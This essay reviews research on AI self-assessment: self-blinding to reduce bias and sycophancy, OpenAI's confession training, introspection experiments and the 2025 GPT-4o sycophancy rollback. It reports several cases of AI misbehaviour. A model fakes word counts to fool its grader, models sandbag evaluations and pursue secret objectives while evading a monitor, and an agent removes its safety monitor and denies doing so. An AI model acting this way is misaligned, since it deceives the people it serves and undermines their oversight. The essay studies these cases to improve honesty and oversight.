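In Chae and colleagues' unlabeled test, Grok 4.3 rated its own story selections 0.67 points below the others, and a small Qwen model rated its own 0.90 below. Selections rated poorly by their own maker were generally rated poorly by most of the other judges too, so these two models may have been accurate rather than biased.

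These results count against the idea that language models have a general drive to protect their own work. The bias is also harder to correct, because a developer cannot reduce every self-assessment by the same amount. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating each judge's bias and subtracting it from that judge's ratings. The estimate has to be specific to the task, since the same model can rate one quality fairly and another with bias. The method also needs some independent ratings to start from.

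## Language models that consult a blinded copy

Besides hiding who wrote a piece of work, a new conversation can hide other facts from a model, such as a job applicant's race or which party in a dispute is the user. Researchers call this blinding, and scientists sometimes use it when analyzing their own data.

People cannot blind themselves to something they already know, but they can try to imagine what they would have done without knowing it. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips had 1,001 adults play Battleship or Hangman as if they had not just seen the solution. They took about as many guesses as players who really had not seen it. Judging other people fairly is harder, and even well-meaning people fail to set aside an applicant's race or gender.

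Unlike a person, a language model can send a question to a fresh copy of itself, which has the same weights but has not seen the conversation. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

### Measuring the effect of race and gender

Christian and Mazor used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to award someone a scholarship or give a patient priority for a kidney transplant. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Each decision came in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two genders, which made 520 in all. The blinded baseline was the model's answer to another version, which left out race and gender and called the person "they".

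Christian and Mazor adapted the decisions from a set of 70 that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2023. A language model wrote the original versions, and their wording varied with race and gender. For example, one 60-year-old military recruit was described as "elderly" when she was a white woman and "young" when she was a Black woman. A model that treated the two differently might have been responding to the adjective. Christian and Mazor therefore dropped five flawed decisions and rewrote the rest as templates in which only race, gender and the matching pronouns changed.

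Answers were measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A value of 0 means that "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Without any instruction about bias, Qwen's answers differed from its blind answers by 1.34 on average. A shift of that size would change a 50% chance of "yes" to 79% or 21%.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

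The researchers tried three instructions. One told the model not to discriminate, another told it to ignore race and gender, and the third asked what it would have decided if it had not known either. The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups but did not eliminate them, and occasionally backfired.

Meanwhile, the answers moved further from the blind ones. Under the last instruction, the average distance rose from 1.34 to 5.46 for Qwen and from 3.85 to 9.24 for GPT-4.1.

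The instruction can narrow the gap between groups while moving the model further from its blind answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's blind answer to an application has log-odds of 1, a 73% chance of "yes". When race is included, the model gives an applicant of one race 1.5 and an otherwise identical applicant of another race 0.5. After the instruction, it gives them −2.8 and −3.2. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, but the model now rejects both applicants almost every time, when its blind answer would usually have been to accept them. An audit that compared only the two groups would show an improvement.

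Log-odds can exaggerate such changes when a model is already nearly certain. A rise from 5 to 14 is about as large as GPT-4.1's average distance but moves the chance of "yes" only from 99.3% to almost 100%. Some of the increase may therefore reflect greater certainty rather than different decisions.

Christian and Mazor also asked the model to rewrite the question without race and gender, then answer the new version in the same conversation as if it had never seen the original. To avoid testing the model's editing skills, they inserted a correct rewrite as its reply. This redaction could help, but it did not reliably recover the blind answer. The original question was still in the conversation and could influence the answer.

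Other models have similar trouble ignoring what they learned in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to forecast events using only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably read about the outcomes. The others happened later. The instruction closed only 48% of the accuracy gap between the two sets, which human forecasters had found about equally hard. The models' chains of thought rarely mentioned anything from after the cutoff, so a reader would have concluded that the models had complied.

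Some newer models are better at keeping a fact out of what they write. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play characters who could not hear or understand a conversation in the model's input. Eleven models with public weights usually revealed what the conversation was about, even though most could correctly state what their character had perceived. Five of six commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely revealed it. However, changing the input format raised the rate at which Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed the hidden fact from zero to about 21%.

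Not mentioning a fact is also easier than judging as if it were unknown, because the fact can influence a verdict without appearing in it. The method that worked for all 11 public models was to remove the fact from their input, which reduced the leak to zero.

### Asking a copy that never saw the fact

Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for doing this themselves. The model writes a question and sends it to a new instance of itself, which sees nothing else. The copy's answer returns to the original conversation, and the original model makes the final decision.

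The models did not use the tool reliably. Qwen often consulted a copy about the race and gender decisions, but GPT-4.1 almost never did unless an instruction mentioned bias. In disputes between the user and someone else, Qwen almost never consulted a copy, while GPT-4.1 did so in roughly 20–70% of cases, depending on the instruction. The models often sent the copy too little information to judge these disputes.

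Redacting a question properly also takes care. Removing "female" does little if "her" appears in the next sentence. The researchers therefore supplied a correctly redacted question and the copy's answer to see how the models would use them. On the race and gender decisions, both models overwhelmingly adopted the copy's answer. This method brought their final answers closer to the blind ones than any other method did, and no group had a statistically significant advantage or disadvantage. Self-blinding can therefore work very well, provided that someone else redacts the question.

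With a blinded copy, an auditor can also run the counterfactual test on a single decision, which is impossible with a human reviewer. If a model gives an applicant a 30% chance of "yes" and a copy that isn't shown the applicant's race gives the same application 60%, the auditor can see the effect of race in that one case.

GPT-4.1's probabilities varied between identical requests, so Christian and Mazor averaged them over 50 requests. Redacting a fact can introduce new information. For example, a model might take "they" to mean that the applicant is non-binary, and the copy would then not be entirely blind to gender.

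### Siding with the user

Christian and Mazor then tested self-blinding on sycophancy, here meaning a model's tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes. They always included both parties' full accounts and changed only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side".

GPT-4.1's log-odds of favoring a party were 9.34 higher on average when that party was the user. In an otherwise evenly balanced dispute, this means a 99% chance of siding with a party who is the user and a 1% chance of siding with one who is not. For Qwen the difference was 16.10, and the model showed a strong bias towards the user in all 60 disputes.

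Instructions had little effect on Qwen, but telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favor the other party, by 5.94. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found a similar reversal when it asked seven models to keep a secret out of unrelated writing. The secret influenced their choice of words, and when a stronger instruction told them to avoid anything associated with it, they did this so consistently that the avoidance became a clue. In both experiments, the information still affected the models' responses, but in the opposite direction.

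The blinded copy received random letters in place of "my side" and "their side". Both models usually accepted the copy's verdict, but more often when it favored the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts for the user and 76% of those against, while Qwen accepted 94% and 89%. Consulting the copy reduced sycophancy far more than the instructions did, but a statistically significant bias remained.

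### Knowing and unnoticed bias

A model that sides with the user before consulting a blinded copy may be unable to work out what it would have said otherwise. That inability can't explain siding with the user after seeing the copy's verdict, so Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. Race and gender bias, by contrast, largely disappeared once the models saw the blind answer, as one would expect if they hadn't noticed the bias before.

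The evidence that the models knew they were biased is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Acceptance rates differed by only 5 to 7 percentage points, and for each model, the difference under one of the instructions could have been due to chance. A model that treated the copy's verdict as a second opinion would also accept it more readily when it matched the answer the model already favored, even if the model did not recognize that preference as a bias.

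When a model overrides its blinded copy's answer, the override is still useful to an auditor, whatever caused it. The question sent to the copy, the copy's answer and the model's final decision are all in plain text. The auditor can see what the model withheld from the copy and whether it followed the copy's answer, without relying on the model's explanation.

### Reasoning through the opposite case

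A model may not always need a blinded copy. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) gave six models contested yes-or-no questions, each followed by a remark such as "It is certainly the case" or its opposite. Telling the models not to be sycophantic did not reliably help, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

Bhalla and Gligorić then showed the models ten worked examples. Each included reasoning about what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, and if the user's opinion were ignored. This resembles the "consider the opposite" procedure that helped students judge studies of the death penalty more evenly. The effect of the user's remark fell to nearly zero in most models. With the most confident remarks, Gemma 3 4B still said "yes" more than twice as often when the user leaned toward "yes", and Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected by about as much.

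These results suggest that Christian and Mazor's instructions failed partly because the models had to answer in a single word and had no room to reason. However, Bhalla and Gligorić measured whether opposite remarks led to the same answers, not whether those answers matched what the model would have said without any remark. The race and gender experiment shows that a model can become more even-handed while moving away from its blind answer.

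### What a copy cannot correct

Self-blinding requires someone to know which fact to hide and to find every trace of it. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés that omitted names but included details such as languages and hobbies. The models could identify the applicants' ethnicity almost perfectly, and they tended to favor résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably reduce the bias.

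Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, made the listed languages identical, and nine models still identified the applicant's background about 76% of the time. But the background changed the models' suitability scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100. This result may be compatible with that of Tan and colleagues, because they counted how often each group received the top score for a job, and a very small difference in scores can decide which group receives it.

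Hiding a fact can also remove useful information. Knowing who paid for a safety study might bias a model's review, but it also gives the model a good reason to read the study more carefully.

A copy also shares every bias that does not depend on the hidden fact. Howe and Carroll's model was trained to recommend the guaranteed outcome, so its copy would presumably recommend it too. A new conversation removes the cue behind self-attribution bias but does not fill gaps in the model's knowledge. The copy also has the same knowledge from training, so when reviewing its developer's product, it might recognize the product from its description even with the name removed.

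Both of Christian and Mazor's models are old by current standards, and racial bias in language models has changed since they were released. Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026) gave 14 models pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. None of the later models significantly favored white names. Most favored Black names, by up to 3 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (*Can AI Judge You?*, 2026) found little or no name-based bias in four models.

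A correction designed for GPT-3.5-turbo would have made many of its successors less fair. Comparing a model with its own blinded copy avoids this problem because it measures the bias of the model in use.

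## Language models trained to confess

Besides blinding a model to information, developers can reward it for being honest. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that OpenAI trained to report its own failures. The results are probably the best evidence so far that a language model can usefully examine itself.

### A separate report with a separate reward

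The model first answers the user as usual. A system message then prompts it to write a confession, a second output about the first. In it, the model lists every instruction and objective, stated or implied, that its answer should have met. It assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any ambiguities and difficult judgment calls.

During training, the reward for the answer depends on many things, such as correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never changes the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets another for the admission. The equivalent for a safety reviewer would be a guarantee that she keeps her bonus whatever she admits, plus a second payment for an accurate account of her review.

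The confession's reward applies only to the text of the confession, so it does not reinforce the answer that came before, even if that answer cheated in an obvious way that was easy to confess. The separation is incomplete, however, because the same weights produce both outputs. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that training for honesty this way could in theory make the model worse at its ordinary work, and proposes putting the honest behavior in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays inactive while the model answers.

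### Why admitting a fault can be easier than defending it

The grader of the confessions is also a model, and it usually has no record of whether the answer complied, so the confessing model could learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that fooling it will rarely be worth the effort.

They imagine a hard programming task on which the model has a 10% chance of writing code that works and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with code that does not. Cheating earns more reward on average, so training reinforces it. The model is then asked to confess. If denying the cheat would again fool the grader 50% of the time, but the grader would accept an honest confession 90% of the time, then confessing earns more reward on average.

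An honest confession is easy to write, because the model can point to the lines of code that trick the test. It is also easy to check, because the grader has to verify one specific claim instead of searching the whole program for faults. Even a fairly poor grader rewards honesty more than lying, as long as it accepts true confessions more often than false denials.

The argument works best for deliberate cheating, where the model has the evidence at hand. A model that has misunderstood its task will sincerely report that it complied. If the grader shares the misunderstanding, it may reward that report, so training could reinforce the mistake.

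### The word-count experiment

OpenAI's researchers tested the argument by using a weak grader. They asked the model for texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and an older model that was bad at counting graded both the answers and the confessions.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its chain of thought that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then added "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

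As training went on, the model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, and the grader caught fewer of the wrong counts. Over the same period, the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues' argument predicts this, because a grader that cannot reliably check a whole letter can still check one sentence that the confession says is the wrong length.

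The experiment is a favorable case for confessions, because word counts are either right or wrong. In the chef example, the model had also noted in advance that it might miss the word counts. The model and its grader would have a much harder time judging whether a safety report plays down a worrying result.

### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all test cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails to confess when it misbehaves. A model that broke its instructions in 5 of 100 cases and never confessed would score 5%, which is almost as good.

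*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the research, gives figures that show the difference. They come from five tests of hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated in 42.1% of cases and failed to confess in 2.9% of all cases, so it missed about 7% of its hallucinations. That is still a good result, but the rate is more than twice 2.9%. The four shares add up to only 95.3%, so the model could have missed anywhere from 6% to 16% of its hallucinations, depending on what happened in the remaining cases.

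The table also shows that 22% of the model's confessions to hallucination were false. A model that confessed to everything would never miss a fault, so a low rate of missed faults means little without the rate of false alarms.

Averages also obscure differences between tests. When the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 tests, but in the other test it hid or overlooked most of its misbehavior. A developer worried about a particular kind of fault needs the confession rate for that kind.

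### Faults the model does not recognize

According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed faults came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realize it had made a mistake. The company presents this as reassuring, because it means the model was not trying to mislead anyone.

Confession training can find only faults that the model recognizes, which is a serious limitation for detecting motivated reasoning. A liar could admit the truth if the incentives changed, but a motivated reasoner's honest report would repeat the same conclusion.

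One test looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. When Barak and colleagues read them, they found that most of the apparent misses were borderline cases, in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. An auditor looking for motivated reasoning needs to know that motive.

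Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor, a model that checks another model's behavior. In some tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. It often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. The researchers consider these tests a poor match for confessions because following a hint is not necessarily wrongdoing. That defense is fair, but it also means the method is not designed to find hidden influences.

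Barak and colleagues acknowledge that, because the confession has a fixed form, a model might answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A chain of thought may reveal such a problem by accident. But confessions still worked when the model had written no chain of thought, so they could remain useful if future models reason in ways that people cannot read.

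The model also confesses in the original conversation, the setting in which Khullar and colleagues found that models overrate their own failing code. Barak and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, because the model can draw on the activations it had while answering, including anything it did not write down. They had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about another model's.

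### Whether there was any dishonesty to remove

Sam Marks, who works on similar methods at Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI's training had made the model more honest. The training tasks gave the model no particular reason to lie in a confession, and GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training. When OpenAI's researchers examined the faults the trained model had failed to confess, they found none that it had left out intentionally. Marks asked whether the untrained model had intentionally left any out. Gabriel Wu, one of the researchers, reported that they had checked and again found none.

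Training cannot have made the model stop hiding things if it was not hiding anything before. Marks first suspected that the model had only learned what its grader rewarded. Wu replied that the final tests used a different grader, which checked for one specific misbehavior in each test, and Marks withdrew that explanation. Marks then suggested that training had made the confessions more thorough without making the model more honest.

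Boaz Barak agreed that the tests were not designed to provoke dishonest confessions and that the untrained model already did well, but thought the trained confessions were better and more precise. Wu thought honesty might have improved too, but that longer confessions might also give a grader more sentences to interpret as an admission. False confessions had risen slightly on some tests.

Wu considered the word-count experiment a better answer to Marks, because the model had learned to deceive its grader without anyone intending it. But the researchers had not repeated the experiment without confession training. Barak expected that the confessions' accuracy would have stayed flat without it. Marks thought accuracy might have improved anyway, because in similar unpublished experiments, models that learned to cheat had not started hiding it when asked. Without that comparison, the experiment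 shows that confessions can remain honest while answers get worse, but not that confession training is the reason.

A more thorough confession is useful whether or not the model has become more honest. But a model that has learned to be thorough without becoming more honest might leave things out when it has a strong reason to.

### Admitting to a secret objective

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested a model that did lie. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, it answered a factual question, correctly in half of them, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with a secret objective. In one, it was told to arrange travel for conference visitors using only American Airlines flights, even though these were far more expensive, and to keep this objective confidential.

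Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted to having one when it did, and it made false admissions in at most 1% of the runs where it had no secret objective. The F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives detected with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

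Training the model to admit simple factual mistakes carried over to a very different situation, even though the model had instructions to lie. However, it still completed its secret objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as it had before the training.

According to Marks, the training worked only because there was dishonesty to correct. The training conversations had also taught the model to give false answers to half the questions. In an unpublished follow-up, training on the truthful admissions alone had almost no effect, probably because the model already made such admissions before training.

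The secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to be willing to repeat what it could read. Li and colleagues caution that the method may not work for objectives a model acquired through training, because the model may be unable to put them into words.

Models also make false denials outside experiments. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a program's safety monitor and then falsely denied it to the programmer, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

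### What a model can report about its own preferences

A model that is willing to confess can still report only what it knows about itself. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured this knowledge by giving models preferences that the models could not have guessed. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. The options in each choice differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each character preferred the option with the higher score

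*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *x* is the value of an attribute, rescaled to make the attributes comparable, and each *w* is a weight that the researchers drew at random between −100 and 100. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. They also asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, in separate conversations where the models could not see their earlier choices and work out the weights from them.

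The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, so the reports accounted for between a quarter and a third of the variation in the actual weights. For the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense does not explain the result.

Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best results in people. The training also raised the correlations for reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

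This is encouraging, because a preference acquired through training is the kind of interest Howe and Carroll's model had. But the researchers asked only about five attributes they already knew were relevant. A model could report accurately on all five without mentioning an influence that was not on the list. Morris and colleagues' study of people choosing homes has the same limitation.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves in terms that match those choices, without examining how they decide.

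A model can also act on a preference long before it can report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, whose weights are public. Early in training, the largest model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to make the right choices but not to describe them accurately.

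Atkinson and colleagues then compared which parts of the network mattered for making a choice and for reporting the preference behind it. The overlap was greater in models that reported accurately (average similarity 0.34) than in models that did not (0.08). An auditor could in principle use this measure to decide whether to believe a self-report. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on artificial preferences of this kind.

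Models seem to know much less about their everyday behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do, given an abstract description of a situation, with what they did in that situation. The average correlation was 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behavior. Asking what AI assistants in general would do raised the correlation to 0.16 and removed most of the understatement. The pattern resembles the bias blind spot in people.

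### Noticing an injected concept

Accurate self-reports can come from background knowledge or from habits learned in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model can detect a concept inserted into its own activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

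Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. A trial counted as a success only if the model also reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

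Lindsey stresses that the model usually failed. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that injections were possible, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the concept.

A related experiment suggests that models use their earlier activations when judging whether an output was intentional. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked the model about it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The model's account depended on its internal state, but altering that state from outside could make the account false.

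Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results do not establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they say, a model must use information about its internal state that is not available from its input, and it must represent that state as its own instead of merely reacting to it. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large would often be right, but nobody would say it was introspecting.

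Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. In these, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input predicted the labels about as well, so the models may not have used any knowledge of their own activations.

Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, because the injection does not appear in the input. But a model could pass by noticing something odd without knowing that it was in its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Lindsey's basic result had held for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, but they often reported these prompts as injections too. When the researchers had them choose between a manipulated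 prompt, an injection and neither, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the version of Claude that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic has the necessary access. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while also naming a concept injected during that sentence, so they may separate text from injections better than Llama and Qwen do. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found that a model's responses carried some information about which of nine concepts researchers had injected earlier. A general sense that something was odd would not provide that information. But the injected pattern may have persisted and influenced the answer without any self-monitoring.

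Lindsey can therefore conclude that some of a model's statements about itself depend on its internal state, so not all of them are invented. Singh and colleagues argue that nobody has yet shown that models monitor that state, but they leave open whether models can. They suggest combining better controls with evidence about the mechanism inside the network. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides evidence about the mechanism by identifying internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it places the injection.

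Even on Lindsey's more favorable reading, a model that examines itself and reports finding nothing provides little more reassurance than a person who does the same. With a 20% detection rate and no false alarms, such a report would lower a 50% chance that a concept had been injected only to 44%. A bias acquired in training would probably be harder to notice than an injected concept, because the bias is part of the model's normal activity, so a model that can detect only unusual activity would miss it.

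## How OpenAI's internal review passed a flattering model in April 2025

AI companies also examine themselves when they review their own models before release. Most of these reviews stay private. One exception is OpenAI's review of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

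### The update and its withdrawal

According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

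When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the updated model replied that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some of the model's behavior was more dangerous. According to OpenAI, it validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

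OpenAI traces the problem to training. Its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

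Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and user ratings for the rest, the frank answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to favor flattery even though the frank answer still scores higher on the main signal.

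### What each stage of the review found

OpenAI describes four kinds of check that a new version goes through before release:

| Stage | What it examines | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model feels to use, and whether it follows OpenAI's principles | Some testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off |
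| Safety tests | Mostly harm caused by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Trials with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of these stages included a specific test for sycophancy. Fortune reported at the time that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of launch reviews. The company also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches.

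The trial with users could not fill this gap, because people often like being flattered. It also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just begun using as a reward in training. A model trained to earn approval will probably earn it in a trial, whether it has become more useful or only more agreeable.

This left the expert testers as the people most likely to notice the problem. OpenAI writes that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company then had to decide whether to withhold the update because of these subjective impressions, despite good test results and a successful trial. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI does not mention having set a rule in advance for how serious an objection had to be to stop a launch.

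### What OpenAI's accounts left out

OpenAI published a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days before the fuller one. In it, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers or the decision to overrule them. The programmer Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but compared the fuller account to a good outage postmortem, the analysis engineers publish after a service fails. The fuller account is also more believable because it contains an embarrassing admission that OpenAI could have left out.

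OpenAI's public account of the episode is still a form of self-examination. Like a model's confession, it can contain only what its writers noticed and were willing to report, and they knew that journalists, regulators and possibly lawyers would read it. Outsiders have since added several facts.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too prone to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. This account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of testers who sensed something slightly off. Both could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but OpenAI's wording would then be misleading about how much its staff knew.

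Four employees also told the reporters that people in the trial were more likely to return to this version every day. By then the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. In its account, OpenAI mentions only "usage patterns" and does not say what they showed.

The restored version also had problems. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates, including the restored one, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

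OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) that ziyunli excerpts. Engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates because the model was so popular, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

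These reports also have weaknesses. Many of the employees spoke anonymously and after the update had failed. Hindsight bias could make an earlier warning seem clearer than it was, and people who objected at the time have a reason to emphasize their objections.

### Biased weighing or a missing measurement

OpenAI may have given more weight to the evidence for release because it wanted to release the update. It had a strong commercial interest in a version that people would return to every day. The objection came from people whose job was to catch problems that didn't show up in the metrics, and the company set it aside and relied on metrics that flattery could be expected to improve.

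It is also possible that OpenAI made an ordinary mistake because it had no measurement of flattery. Its managers had to weigh favorable results from several tests against testers' vague impression that something was wrong. A manager with nothing to gain might have made the same choice, particularly if testers often complained about updates that turned out well.

How much weight testers' objections deserve depends on how much more often they object to flattering updates than to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all updates are too flattering, and that user trials go well for 90% of the flattering ones and 70% of the rest. A successful trial then raises the chance that an update is too flattering from 50% to 56%. If testers object to 60% of flattering updates and only 20% of the others, an objection raises that chance further, to 79%. If they object to 60% of both kinds,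 the chance stays at 56%, and ignoring the objection would be reasonable. OpenAI has said that its testers were right in April 2025, but one case does not establish how reliable they are.

The lack of a test does not rule out bias either. In Kunda's account, motivated reasoning begins with the search for evidence, and a company with an interest in pleasing users may be slow to build a test that penalizes it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but also that OpenAI was already working on one when it released the update. OpenAI's delay may only reflect a long list of things to test.

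The most useful evidence would come from decisions where the signals were reversed, with testers liking an update and the user trial going badly. If OpenAI found reasons to doubt the trial instead of holding the update back, that would suggest it favors whatever evidence supports release rather than trusting trials because they are quantitative. Messages written before the April decision would also help, especially if someone proposed a delay to test for sycophancy and someone else gave reasons against it.

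None of this evidence appears to be public. It may exist in records that state officials are seeking. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for documents on topics including sycophancy and user retention. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed that October, alleging that OpenAI deliberately engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to build trust, and then abused that trust. If the states are right about ChatGPT in general, the explanation would be a deliberate choice rather than motivated reasoning or an honest mistake.

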